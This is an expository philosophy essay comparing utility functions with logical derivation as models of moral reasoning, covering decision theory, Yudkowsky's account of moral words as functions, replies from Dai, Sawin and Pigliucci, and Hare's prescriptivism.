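# Utility Functions as a Model of Values, and Whether Moral Reasoning Is Logical Derivation

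## Utility functions, moral theories and logical arguments: the basic ideas

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, giving a higher number to whichever of two outcomes is preferred. Economists use utility functions to describe what people buy and which risks they take. Some philosophers also use them to model a person's values, including moral values. If someone thinks a stranger going hungry is worse than losing an afternoon of her own time, her utility function gives the stranger's hunger the lower number.

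In a different model, drawn from logic, moral thinking resembles a derivation. It starts from a description of the circumstances (Ann promised to return a book) and ends with an ought statement, a sentence about what someone should, must or may do (Ann ought to return it). A moral rule links the two, and on this model the function of a word like "ought" is to take a thinker from the description to the ought statement.

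A utility function compares outcomes and does not represent duties as such, whereas a logical derivation can conclude that someone has a duty without comparing anything. The two models therefore seem to conflict, but a person who reasons by rules might also have values that fit a utility function. It is not obvious in advance which description is more fundamental.

### From a ranking to a utility function

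The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) builds a utility function from one person's ranking of three holiday destinations. She likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. This preference ordering is complete because she can compare any two of the cities (a tie would count as a comparison). It is transitive because she puts Cardiff above Bangkok, Bangkok above Amsterdam, and Cardiff above Amsterdam. If she put Amsterdam above Cardiff but kept her other two preferences, no numbers could fit them all, since Amsterdam's number would have to be higher than itself.

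We can turn the ranking into a utility function by assigning 1 to Amsterdam, 2 to Bangkok and 3 to Cardiff. The numbers 0, 99 and 100 would do just as well, as would −5, 0 and a million, because all three sets put the cities in the same order, and the order is all we know about her so far. The size of the gaps between the numbers has no meaning, so the small gap between 99 and 100 doesn't imply that she finds Bangkok almost as good as Cardiff.

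For three cities completeness is a mild assumption. Across everything a person might care about it is a good deal stronger: is it better that two more people learn to read, or that two more people live to sixty? Someone may have no answer. Whether that leaves a gap in her preferences depends on what a preference is. Some economists identify preferences with choices, and on their view she fills the gap as soon as she has to choose. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice, and a person can choose without having reached one. (Representation theorems, the proofs that preferences meeting stated conditions have a utility function, depend on such assumptions.)

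Choosing under risk takes more than a ranking of outcomes. Suppose one gamble gives a person an equal chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives an equal chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. If the 5 becomes a 10, the four outcomes keep their order, so the new numbers describe the person's ranking just as well. But the averages are now 3 and 5, so the second gamble looks better, even though nothing about the person has changed.

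Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, got round this by asking about gambles directly. Offer the traveller a lottery with Cardiff as the prize and Amsterdam as the consolation, and adjust the odds until she would as soon have the lottery as a certain trip to Bangkok. Say this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. The expected utility of the lottery is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

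Expected utility of the lottery = (1/4 × 0) + (3/4 × 1) = 3/4

Utility of Bangkok = utility of the lottery = 3/4

The numbers now carry more information. Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff, so a scale that put it halfway would misrepresent her preferences. The zero and the size of the unit are still arbitrary, as with Fahrenheit and Celsius. The numbers 1, 4 and 5 therefore work as well as 0, 3/4 and 1, because the gaps between them are in the same proportion.

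The numbers still can't be compared between people. Two travellers can give identical answers about three cities, including about lotteries over them, even if one longs for Cardiff and the other only finds it the least dreary of the three. Their utility functions match, but that doesn't show that sending either one to Cardiff would do the same amount of good.

### What "utility" means

In plain English, "utility" means usefulness. According to John Broome's *‘Utility’* (1999), Jeremy Bentham narrowed it to a thing's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness. W. S. Jevons brought Bentham's definition into economics in the nineteenth century. Later economists came to use the word for the good produced rather than the tendency to produce it, so that a person's "utility" meant her own good. In the 1930s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists who wanted to remove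 Bentham's psychology of pleasure from their subject argued that utility should represent only the order of a person's preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern later reintroduced magnitudes, but derived them from preferences rather than feelings.

The word "utility" is now used for a number that summarises preferences, a quantity of happiness, and the good that utilitarians want people to maximise, and these can differ.

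A utility function that summarises a person's preferences may not measure their happiness. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, imagine a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he does not mind which toaster he uses. A utility function based on his preferences therefore gives both toasters the same number, even though only one of them hurts him.

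This can also happen without amnesia. Kahneman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, which Kahneman ran with three other researchers, in which 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water twice. One trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The other began with the same 60 seconds and continued for 30 more while the experimenter let the water warm to 15°C, which most people still found unpleasant, but less so. When asked which trial they wanted to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one. The longer trial was worse on any measure that adds up pain over time, because it included the whole of the shorter trial plus another 30 seconds of discomfort. People seem to have chosen by their memory of the episode, which the milder ending had improved.

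These choices do not establish that the people preferred more pain. The same paper mentions unpublished experiments in which people compared hypothetical records of a long and a short trial and almost always chose the short one. Choices from memory and choices from a description can therefore support different utility functions, and someone has to decide which of them expresses what the person values. Assigning utilities also doesn't require the chooser to have feelings. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, computed utilities for AI language models from their answers to a long series of questions about which of two outcomes they would prefer.

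The gap between preferences and a person's good is easier to miss, and Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, thinks that missing it has done real damage. In his example, the goodness of a day for someone is just the number of hours she spends thinking about deep philosophical problems. She can have one hour for certain, or toss a coin for two hours or none. The average is one hour either way, but she might sensibly prefer the certain hour because she dislikes risking a wasted day. If no hours has a utility of 0 and two hours has a utility of 1, the coin toss has an expected utility of 1/2. Because she prefers the certain hour, its utility must be higher than 1/2, even though one hour is exactly half as good for her as two. Her utility function therefore depends on both her caution and her good, and nobody can infer either from it without making an assumption about the other.

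Economists have disagreed about how much this matters. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1951 that one could square all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers and describe the same behaviour as maximising the expected square root. The original scale is more convenient, but Arrow thought this gave it no special ethical standing. John Harsanyi held that the numbers do belong in ethics because they reflect how much importance people attach to their needs and interests. Broome replies that Harsanyi inferred this from the word "utility", which the theory defines only as a number that represents preferences. Broome grants that Harsanyi had a better argument available in his own work. But the objection to inferring this from the word seems right, and it applies to anyone who infers "she gets what is good for her" from "she maximises her utility".

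Utilitarians want to maximise the good. Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick took the good to be happiness, which they understood as pleasure and the absence of pain. Many of their successors disagree. Robert Nozick described a machine that would give people the experience of friendship and achievement without real friends or achievements. It seems reasonable to refuse to plug in, which suggests that something besides pleasure matters. Some utilitarians therefore take the good to be the satisfaction of preferences. But a person may prefer to drink a glass of acid because she thinks it is beer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* observes, and satisfying that preference would do her no good. Other utilitarians count more things as good, such as knowledge, beauty, friendship or freedom.

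Even a utilitarian who cares only about preferences cannot rely on the decision theorist's numbers alone. She has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, and the case of the two travellers shows that their utility functions do not provide a way to make that comparison.

### Families of moral theory

Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences, usually on how good they are. Consequentialists differ over which consequences are good. Deontologists, who defend duty-based ethics, hold that an act is right when it conforms to a moral norm, and most add that some acts are wrong however good the results. *Deontological Ethics* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the standard example of a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing one healthy patient for his organs. If nothing else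 were at stake, a simple consequentialism would require the killing, and a deontologist would forbid it. Virtue ethicists begin with the character traits that make someone a good person, such as honesty and kindness.

Utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics often recommend the same act for different reasons. One example is a passer-by who plainly should help someone in need. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), the utilitarian points to the increase in well-being, the deontologist to a rule such as "Do unto others as you would be done by", and the virtue ethicist to the fact that helping would be charitable. Each can also take account of what the others mention. A consequentialist can praise honesty as a trait that tends to have good effects, and a deontologist can treat it as a habit of doing one's duty. They disagree about whether consequences, duties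 or virtues explain the other two.

A function that scores outcomes seems well suited to consequentialism. It is less obvious how such a function could represent a norm that forbids the surgeon's act whatever the score, or the difference between someone who tells the truth because lying would be dishonest and someone who tells it because they fear getting caught.

### An argument about a promise

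Logicians use "argument" for a set of sentences in which some, the premises, support another, the conclusion. Here is Ann's case set out in full:

1. People ought to do whatever they have promised to do.
2. Ann promised to return the book.
3. So Ann ought to return the book.

The argument is valid, which means that its conclusion must be true if all its premises are true. A valid argument can still have false premises and a false conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all spider monkeys are elephants, no elephants are animals, so no spider monkeys are animals. Most logicians hold that validity depends only on an argument's form, so an argument stays valid if its subject matter changes but its form doesn't. If we replace "promised to do" with "dreamed of doing" in Ann's argument, and Ann dreamed of robbing a bank, it follows just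 as strictly that she ought to rob one.

A valid argument is sound if all its premises are true. Anyone who relies on the argument about the book needs it to be sound, and that depends on whether line 1 is true. Line 1 is probably too strong as stated, since a person may have promised to do something terrible.

An inference rule lets us infer one sentence from others. The rule in Ann's case lets us infer "this has that feature" from "everything of this kind has that feature" and "here is something of this kind". The rule is not an unstated premise of the argument. If we added it as a premise, we would still need a rule for getting from the longer list of premises to the conclusion, and adding that rule as a premise would create the same need again, without end.

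In conversation people skip line 1. "You promised, so you ought to do it" sounds complete, as does "Juan is a bachelor, so he is not married", but neither is valid by its form alone. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, some logicians would say that the remark about Juan has an unspoken premise, that all bachelors are unmarried. Others would say that the inference depends on the meaning of "bachelor", which is an unmarried man. The remark about the promise can be read in the same two ways. "Promises create obligations" may be a premise that a person could understand and still reject, in which case it needs support from something other than the meaning of "promise". Or perhaps somebody who rejects it has not grasped what a promise is, in which case at least one moral rule is part of the meaning of a word.

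A letter or a witness can establish line 2, but it is much harder to say what would establish line 1. David Hume doubted that any collection of facts about what is the case could establish what ought to be done. Moral theories disagree about where line 1 comes from. For a deontologist, it may be a basic norm or follow from one. A virtue ethicist might appeal to what a faithful person would do. A classic utilitarian denies that the past promise matters in itself and holds that if Ann would do wrong by keeping the book, that is because of what would happen to other people afterwards.

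The utilitarian's answer raises a further question, whether a score on outcomes could replace line 1 altogether. The argument would then run as follows:

1. People ought to do whatever leads to the highest-scoring outcome.
2. Returning the book leads to the highest-scoring outcome.
3. So Ann ought to return the book.

This argument is also valid. It no longer mentions the promise, but it still relies on an "ought", now in a different first premise. A person could accept every number in the scoring and still ask why she should act on it. The replacement also changes which acts count as duties. If the lender has forgotten about the book and Ann would enjoy it more than he would, the new line 2 may be false even though the old one is still true.

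One remedy is to change how outcomes are scored. A consequentialist who counts false belief as bad in itself can say that Ann's promise led the lender to expect the book back, and that keeping it would make his belief false. This gives the promise some weight even where nobody suffers, though perhaps not much if the lender has forgotten. The consequentialist could also count a broken promise as bad in itself. Some philosophers have argued that, with enough such adjustments, any plausible moral theory can be shown to be a form of consequentialism. Others think this won't work for some theories, and even some who accept the claim worry that if every theory is consequentialist, we learn little about a theory by calling it that.

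## The proposal that moral words are functions from circumstances to oughts

Ann's argument about the book and the utilitarian's rival version both start from a premise containing "ought", and neither explains where that premise comes from. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, looked for an explanation in what people's minds do when they judge that something is right. In blog posts from 2008 to 2012 he proposed that a word like "should" stands for a function, in the mathematician's sense of a rule that takes an input and returns an output. Doubling takes 3 and returns 6. The function behind "should" takes a set of circumstances and returns a verdict on what someone should do. (Academic philosophers have related theories, which explain a moral word by the inferences it licenses.)

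### How one "should" leads to another

In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a child on a railway track with a train coming. A switch will stop the train, pulling a string will flip the switch, and pressing a button will pull the string. If the child should live, someone should flip the switch, so someone should pull the string, so someone should press the button. The "should" travels backwards in time, from an effect to its cause. Yudkowsky found this inference harder to doubt than any particular moral belief. During a sceptical period he could imagine that human life had no value, but it never occurred to him to imagine a morality in which people should save the child and pull the string but should not flip the switch or press the button.

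An event can also inherit "should" from a general rule. If it is better for any child to live than to die, and Stephanie is a child, then it is better for Stephanie to live than to die. Ann's argument works the same way, with a rule about promises. According to Yudkowsky, people arrive at such rules by treating rightness like any other property of things. Hunters who were glad of a waterskin on their last three hunts conclude that taking one is a good idea in general, which saves them from planning the next hunt from scratch. Someone who sees that Martha and Fred have a duty to look after their child, and that Jane and Bob have one too, may conclude that all parents do. Such a generalisation can be wrong even if every case behind it is right, so it isn't the conclusion of a valid argument.

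Either way, the reasoning has to start from some "should". A mugger could tell you that you should give him your wallet, because then he'll have your money, and he should have your money. The first claim is true, so to resist him you have to question the second. But you can also ask why the child should live. Perhaps she'll grow up to be a great scientist, but then why should there be great scientists? General rules don't end the questioning either, since people argue about those too, as they did about slavery.

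The backward step also has limits. Yudkowsky says it holds other things being equal. He adds that duty-based ethics is only slightly less consequentialist than consequentialism, since anyone with a duty to save the child has a duty to press the button. The surgeon case suggests that the difference isn't slight. The five dying patients should live, but a deontologist denies that the surgeon should therefore kill the healthy one. She can accept the whole chain from child to button because pressing a button wrongs nobody. When the means do wrong somebody, she can't infer from the value of the end whether to use them.

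### What the function contains

To show where the questioning might stop, Yudkowsky describes a simple planning machine whose only job is to save children. The machine searches forward from its possible actions and labels every situation it could reach. It also searches backward from situations in which the child lives and labels every situation that leads to one. When a situation has both labels, the machine has a plan and carries it out. For this machine, "should" would mean only "leads to the child living".

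For a human being, the same word stands for a much longer list of questions, including whether everyone survived, whether people are happy and in control of their own lives, and whether there was justice. Nobody could write out the complete list, because people use the function without being able to inspect it. The function also covers more than a person's present opinions, because Yudkowsky includes the arguments that would change her mind if she heard them. A slave owner who approves of slavery may therefore be wrong by the standard that his own word "right" stands for.

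On this account, a question like "why is happiness good?" has no further answer. Happiness is part of the function, so Yudkowsky compares the question to asking why 4 = 4. If someone asks whether she should follow this function at all, he thinks she can answer only by using it.

The moral function is not the utility function that a decision theorist would compute from someone's choices. Yudkowsky says he doesn't really have a fixed set of final values, because he is not a consistent expected utility maximiser, and he presumably thinks the same is true of other people. Later, in 2012, he described moral judgement as an ordering of actions, but he gives no argument that the moral function would produce the complete and transitive ordering of outcomes that a utility function needs.

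The function takes only one input. The word "sexy" could be treated as having two inputs, a person and an admirer whose taste supplies the standard, or it could name one particular taste and need only the person. Yudkowsky takes "right" in the second way. If somebody slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, killing would still be wrong, because by "right" he means the function he uses now, not whatever the pill would put in its place. On this view, moral judgements can be true or false without adding a substance called rightness to physics. Similarly, dividing 17 objects into fives leaves two over, which is a fact about the objects even though the remainder is not an extra thing among them.

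### Dividing a pie

Fairness is a smaller function and easier to examine. Yudkowsky (2012), in *By Which It May Be Judged*, imagines that three people come across a pie at the same moment, on land that nobody owns. Zaire wants all of it. Yancy thinks a third each would be fair. Xannon thinks the fair division is one that takes equal account of everybody's idea of what is fair. Yudkowsky agrees with Yancy. Nobody baked the pie and nothing else distinguishes the three, so fairness here is the procedure of counting the people and dividing the pie by that number. Given these facts, the procedure returns a third for each person.

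Zaire could complain that Yudkowsky has picked the definition he likes. Yudkowsky replies that any conversation needs something to fix its subject. Mathematicians specify that two different numbers never have the same successor to make clear that they are talking about the counting numbers. Equal division likewise fixes the subject of talk about fairness. Yudkowsky thinks Xannon's proposal can't do this, because "fair is whatever everyone thinks is fair" is circular. That seems right if the proposal is a definition. It still works well enough as a way of settling the dispute, provided the other two have their own ideas of what is fair. If Zaire sincerely thinks it fair that he gets everything, splitting the difference between him and Yancy gives Zaire two thirds and the others a sixth each. But this is another procedure, and somebody still has to say why it deserves the name "fair" more than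 equal division does.

Yudkowsky lists three things that could be going on when people disagree about fairness:

1. Someone has made a mistake in the calculation. The simplest case is dividing by three incorrectly. In a harder one, there is only enough pie to keep one of the three people alive, and somebody insists on equal shares although her own principle, properly worked out, calls for a lottery.
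2. Someone has the facts wrong. She thinks there are two pies, or that Zaire has no experiences and so doesn't count.
3. The people are using different functions. They attach the word "fair" to different procedures, and they want different things.

Better arithmetic would end the first kind of dispute and better information would end the second, but neither would help with the third. It isn't obvious which kind a real dispute is. The person who wants equal shares when only one can survive may have misapplied her principle, or she may hold a different principle, that nobody should get a better chance than anyone else, whatever the consequences. To find out, we would need to see her function, which Yudkowsky has already said nobody can write down.

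Yudkowsky nevertheless concludes that moral judgement is "logic all the way down". He argues that no change to the physical world could make it right to kill babies, not even the discovery of a stone tablet that commanded it, so what is right must be a logical matter and not a physical one. He says we can recognise a logical truth because we can't picture a coherent world in which it is false. But failing to picture such a world is weak evidence that none is possible, and even if killing babies is wrong in every possible world, it doesn't follow that anyone could derive that it is wrong.

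### The tortoise and the need for a process

Even a correct derivation would be useless to a mind that did nothing with it. *Created Already In Motion* (2008), another of Yudkowsky's posts, takes this point from a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, who was also a mathematician. In the dialogue Achilles offers a tortoise an argument from Euclid:

A. Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

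B. The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

Z. So the two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles asks him to accept another premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise accepts C but still not Z. Achilles then proposes D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and he can go on like this forever. Ann's argument would lead to the same regress if someone added its inference rule as a premise.

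Yudkowsky concludes that the tortoise is missing a process rather than a sentence. When a mind believes X and "if X then Y", some process in it has to add Y to its beliefs. He calls such a process a "dynamic". A rock with every line of Euclid written on it would infer nothing, because it has no dynamic.

He makes the same point about morality, using the nonsense word "fuzzle" in place of "right". Suppose a mind believes that if a toddler is on the train tracks, pulling the toddler off is fuzzle, and also believes that a toddler is on the tracks. It may correctly infer that pulling the toddler off is fuzzle, but it still won't move unless a second process passes whatever is fuzzle to the system that controls its limbs. Adding the belief that it is fuzzle to do fuzzle things would not help, just as adding premise C did not.

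A reader named Ari objected that the regress would start again, because the mind would need a second process to run the first and a third to run the second. Yudkowsky answered that processes "don't say things; they do things". This seems to deal with the objection, because a process, unlike an instruction, doesn't need anything else to carry it out.

Other readers raised stronger objections. One pointed out that a mind sends every decision to the system that controls its limbs, even a decision to scratch its nose, so Yudkowsky hasn't yet explained what makes a "should" moral. Another observed that having to start somewhere doesn't mean you have started in the right place. People also often conclude that they ought to do something and then don't do it, which a mind built exactly as Yudkowsky describes could never do.

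### Robots with moral primitives

A more detailed model came out of a 2011 exchange between two bloggers, Will Sawin and Luke Muehlhauser. In *A Defense of Naive Metaethics*, Sawin (2011) argued that statements about what people ought to do don't reduce, by definition, to statements about the physical world. He was replying to Muehlhauser, who thought that an "ought" claim was worth discussing only if it was about how things are. After the two discussed this by phone, Muehlhauser summarized the conversation by describing an imaginary species of robots.

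Each robot has a list of moral primitives, such as "causing physical pain in human infants is forbidden", and ordinary beliefs, such as "cutting an infant's fingers causes physical pain". It also has an "ought" function, which consists entirely of logical relations between moral concepts; for example, nothing can be both permissible and forbidden. Finally, it has rules for movement that make it do what it labels obligatory and avoid what it labels forbidden. A robot can conclude from the primitive and the belief that cutting an infant's fingers is forbidden, and then use the "ought" function to conclude that it is not permissible. The rules for movement keep the robot from doing it. The robots can't read their own code, so they have to guess at their "ought" function from what they find themselves doing and saying.

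Sawin wanted to equate the meaning of "ought" with the role this function plays in producing behaviour. He accepted most of the summary but would have put less weight on relations such as "not both permissible and forbidden" and more on the step from general moral beliefs to particular ones. His function contains nothing about infants or pain, and it has much less content than Yudkowsky's, which includes survival, happiness and justice.

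The difference matters when people disagree. Suppose two robots have the same "ought" function, but only one has a primitive that forbids lying. On Sawin's account, they mean the same thing by "ought" and contradict each other. If the primitives were part of the meaning, as Yudkowsky's account implies, the robots would be using one word for two functions, and neither would be denying what the other said. Sawin thought it a mistake to give "should" a very long definition that lists everything people value, because disagreements about what is important would then look like disagreements about a word. He seems to be right on this point, since people who argue about whether lying is ever permissible think they are arguing about lying, not about what a word means.

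Sawin also argued against defining "ought" by what a person would eventually conclude. It may well be true that something is water, in Bob's language, if and only if Bob would decide that it is water, given all the time and intelligence he wanted, but that can't be what "water" means to Bob. If he used it as his test, he would have to ask what he would decide, and to answer that he would have to ask the same question again. The computer engineer Wei Dai gave a similar example in the comments. You might find the trillionth digit of pi by working out what an idealised version of yourself would say, but "the trillionth digit of pi" doesn't mean "what my idealised self would say". Both examples count against defining "right" by the arguments that would sway someone, but they leave open whether hearing those arguments is a good way to find out what is right.

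In Muehlhauser's model, the rules for movement could include a utility function that ranks combinations of moral verdicts. A robot that had to break one of two duties could then choose the less bad option. It would derive its duties from primitives by inference and use the utility function only when they conflicted, so the two formal models of ethics would describe different stages of one mind. Muehlhauser and Sawin also sketched a human version, in which one part of the mind works out what ought to be done, other parts produce habits and reflexes, and a final part acts on whichever output is strongest. This allows for someone who concludes that she ought to get up and then stays in bed.

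The sketch is a guess about the brain. Sawin expected healthy people to share nearly the same "ought" function, whereas Muehlhauser thought neuroscience was too young for anyone to know. Another reader asked how to distinguish the "ought" function from everything else that affects behaviour, including moral mistakes. This is a good question because a robot that wrongly calls an act permissible behaves exactly like one whose function permits it.

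### Is moral reasoning a kind of proof?

Dai returned to the subject in December 2012, in reply to Yudkowsky's post about the pie. In mathematics, people can check whether an argument is a proof. If it is, and the system is consistent, nobody can prove the opposite. Dai (2012), in *Morality Isn't Logical*, points out that moral philosophy has no such check, and that people constantly overturn one moral argument with another. For all we know, he says, someone who heard the same arguments in a different order, or in a different mood, would reach entirely different conclusions. A person thinking about fairness might just be taking a random walk from one view to the next. Dai offers this only as a possibility, though psychologists have since measured some effects of order.

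Dai then distinguishes two meanings of "morality is logic". The first is that an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure, can describe how people think about morality. He accepts this, but thinks it is equally true of literary criticism. The second is that the procedure is itself a way of doing logic, so that moral reasoning is proof. Only the second claim would justify expecting moral conclusions to be consistent.

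An algorithm can easily give results that depend on order. Suppose someone accepts every moral principle she hears unless it conflicts with one she already holds. If she first hears "never lie" and then "do whatever it takes to protect an innocent person", she accepts the first and rejects the second. If she hears them in the reverse order, she ends up with the opposite view. She followed the same simple algorithm both times, so order effects are no evidence against the claim that an algorithm describes moral thinking. But they are a problem for Yudkowsky's proposal, because a function gives one output for each input. If the verdict on a lie depends on which argument came first, then the circumstances alone don't determine it, and there may be no single function for "right" to stand for. Yudkowsky had allowed for something like this in 2008, when he relied on unheard arguments only to the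 extent that the result would be coherent.

Most of the earlier examples support the claim about algorithms. The child-saving machine and the robots show that a step-by-step procedure could produce verdicts about what to do, though not that people use such a procedure. The pie example comes closer to proof, since anyone who accepts equal division can calculate the shares, but it doesn't prove that equal division is fair.

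One reader answered Dai with a moral proof: every lie is morally prohibited, this act would be a lie, so this act is morally prohibited. The argument is valid whatever mood you are in. Another reader replied with a parody about an invented novelist, Wulky Wilkinsen. Wilkinsen shows colonial alienation, and authors who show colonial alienation are post-utopians, so Wilkinsen is a post-utopian. This argument is also valid, but nobody would conclude from it that literary critics prove their results.

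A third reader asked about lying to a terrorist to protect nuclear launch codes. Most people would say the lie is permissible and give up the first premise of the moral proof. They can't consistently keep both premises and reject the conclusion, but logic doesn't determine which premise to give up. Moral arguments are usually about that choice.

The most careful defence of Yudkowsky came from a commenter called RobbBB, who split Yudkowsky's view into a semantic, a metaphysical and a normative thesis. The semantic thesis is that precise versions of words like "fair" are reasonable candidates for what those words mean, much as a definition based on genomes would reasonably improve on the everyday idea of a dog. The metaphysical thesis is that these precise versions involve nothing stranger than sets, functions and causes, so morality needs no divine commands or special moral particles. The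 normative thesis is that it is useful to keep using moral terms once they are precise.

Dai said that if he granted the semantic thesis, he could think of no objection to the other two. He questioned how anyone would arrive at the precise versions. Reasoning about fairness after choosing an exact definition might well be logical, but choosing the definition takes some other kind of reasoning. That other kind would have to settle the dispute between Yancy and Zaire in the pie example.

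In the same discussion, Yudkowsky conceded that his own moral arguments were appeals to "implicit and hopefully shared reasons-for-action, not derivations from axioms". He still maintained that those reasons have an exact description, even if nobody has found it. Dai asked whether this claim meant anything more than that an algorithm can describe moral thinking. If it didn't, the claim failed to distinguish morality from other subjects. If it meant that the reasons form a consistent set of axioms, nobody knew enough to assert it.

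RobbBB thought mathematics gave grounds for optimism. The Pythagoreans argued about numbers without clear definitions and quarreled over whether irrational numbers exist. Later mathematicians made the subject precise, so careless reasoning in the past doesn't show that a subject can't be reasoned about carefully. Dai agreed, and said he had claimed only that people don't yet know how to reason carefully about morality and might never learn. He also expected morality to be harder than subjects such as decision theory, where one can reasonably hope the right answer is simple.

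Another reader suggested that morality is a mathematical object which people know only through intuition, so they reason about it much as mathematicians reason about a conjecture they can't yet prove. This would explain why moral arguments don't look like proofs even if moral truths are logical. Dai asked which object it was. If it is "whatever I would say after hearing every argument", then I can say anything and be right. The reader replied that this phrase describes the object from outside but isn't what I mean by "morality", which is Sawin's point about Bob and water. But he had no other definition, and he admitted that moral thinking might be a random walk.

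### Logic with premises from biology

Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher at the City University of New York who regards ethics as applied logic, took a position between the two in *LessWrong on morality and logic* (2013). He thought Yudkowsky was right about the pie but wrong that morality is entirely logic, because logic needs premises. Yudkowsky had assumed that life and consciousness are better than paperclips. Pigliucci thought that biology supports this premise, but that logic and physics do not. In his view, morality makes sense only for creatures with certain needs and goals, such as social animals like us.

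One of his readers, Ian Pollock, doubted that the two men disagreed much. Yudkowsky could accept that biology explains why humans care about this function and not about one that counts paperclips. If humans had evolved differently, the function would still give the same outputs, but we wouldn't be using it. The two do disagree if Pigliucci means that biology makes the premises true, and not only that it explains why people believe them. He would then need to derive what people ought to do from facts about human needs, and the post doesn't show how.

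Pigliucci also thought Dai's idea of logic was too narrow, because logic includes inductive and probabilistic reasoning, which isn't held to the standard of mathematical proof. He added that disagreement doesn't show that a question has no answer, since people also deny the evidence on vaccines and climate change. This weakens the argument from disagreement but doesn't supply the check Dai was asking for. Someone who doubts vaccines can look at trial results, but it is much less clear what someone who doubts equal division should look at.

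Pigliucci dismissed talk of algorithms in ethics. Pollock answered that an algorithm is just a step-by-step procedure for reaching a conclusion, and that a moral theory nobody could state in that form is probably incoherent. Pigliucci replied that on so broad a definition, using the word only amounts to asking people to be clear about what they mean, and makes their writing seem more rigorous than it is. But being clear can be hard. Pollock's example was "the greatest good for the greatest number", which leaves open whether to maximise total or average good. If a couple have a child who will be happy, but less happy than most people, the total goes up and the average goes down. Anyone who tried to write the slogan as a procedure would have to choose between total and average good.

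## Moral words explained by the inferences they license

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare reached a view related to Yudkowsky's moral function more than half a century earlier, by thinking about language rather than minds. Hare held that someone who says "you ought to" is prescribing, or telling people what to do, and that moral reasoning applies general prescriptions to particular facts. Later philosophers have tried to explain "right" and "ought" by the inferences that lead to and from claims that use them. If such an explanation works, some moral rules are part of what the words mean.

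### Hare's prescriptions

In *The Language of Morals*, Hare (1952) divides the reasoning behind a decision into two premises. One is a principle, such as "never say what is false". The other states what the person would be doing, in this case saying something false. The conclusion is "don't say it". Hare wanted the second premise to be as factual as possible. An employer who is thinking of sacking a clerk for lateness should state, for example, that the clerk's family would lose its income if he were sacked, and that the other clerks would go on doing his work if he stayed. Evaluative words belong in the principle, because otherwise a word may change its meaning between the two premises without anyone noticing.

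The principle and the conclusion are both commands, and a command can't be true or false, so the usual definition of a valid argument doesn't cover them. In *Snare's Puzzle/Hume's Purpose*, Pigden complains that Hare never properly said what it is for one command to follow from others, and suggests a definition adapted from J. J. C. Smart. A command follows from others, given certain facts, if it is possible to obey the others, but not without obeying it too. "Keep your promises", together with the fact that Ann promised to return the book, then yields "return the book". The definition also explains Hare's rule that no command follows from facts alone, because there is nothing to obey if the premises include no command.

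Some of these inferences are odd. "Post the letter" implies "post the letter or burn it", since anyone who obeys the first command also obeys the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, Bernard Williams rejected this inference because the conclusion seems to permit burning the letter. Hare replied that the first command cancels that suggestion.

Hare said that moral judgements entail commands, not that they are commands. For example, "Ann ought to return the book" entails "let Ann return the book". According to Rønnow-Rasmussen's *Logic, Facts and Representation* (1993), Hare thought it a tautology that nobody can sincerely accept a command addressed to her and fail to carry it out when the time has come and she is able to. So if Ann sincerely thinks she ought to return the book now, and can, she returns it. But people often don't do what they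 think they ought to do. Hare answered that they may be psychologically unable to, or may be using "ought" in a weaker sense. This answer fits an addict fairly well, but it doesn't seem to fit someone who eats the cake she promised to her brother when she could easily have left it alone.

"Ought" sentences also differ grammatically from commands. Bloomfield (1998) points out in *Prescriptions Are Assertions* that "ought" sentences work in the past tense and commands don't. We can say that Ann ought to have returned the book last week, but nobody can order her to have done it. A command also needs no reasons, whereas someone who says "you ought to" without having a reason to give has said very little.

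Hare's other main claim was that moral judgements are universal. Anyone who says that Ann ought to return the book must say the same about everyone in exactly similar circumstances, including herself. The principle behind the judgement can still have exceptions. For example, a learner driver is told always to signal before stopping. She then brakes for a child without signalling, and from then on she accepts the principle with an exception for emergencies. Hare called this a decision of principle, because the exception is general. He thought that a complete justification of an act would have to describe a whole way of life. If someone still asks why she should live like that, there is nothing left to tell her. She has to choose her principles rather than derive them, although she can then derive what to do from them.

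### Whether the logic contains a morality

Hare later tried to derive more from universality. In an example from *Freedom and Reason* (1963), A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put debtors in prison. B can consistently say "I'll have A locked up." But if he says that he *ought* to have A locked up, he has to accept that C ought to do the same to him, and he probably won't. At this stage Hare allowed that a fanatic could escape the argument by sincerely wanting all debtors imprisoned, himself included. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he concluded that anyone who prescribes universally must give everyone's preferences the same weight as her own. That leads to a form of utilitarianism that aims to satisfy preferences as far as possible.

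Critics have made two complaints that seem to conflict. One is that universality is trivial, because it tells us to treat similar cases alike but not which cases are similar. The other is that Hare must have put moral assumptions into his logic, or he could not have derived utilitarianism from it. Bloomfield quotes an example of Hare's in which a bicycle occupies a parking space that a driver wants. Each owner imagines being in the other's position. The cyclist's desire to leave the bicycle there is weaker than the driver's desire to park, so both conclude that the bicycle ought to be moved.

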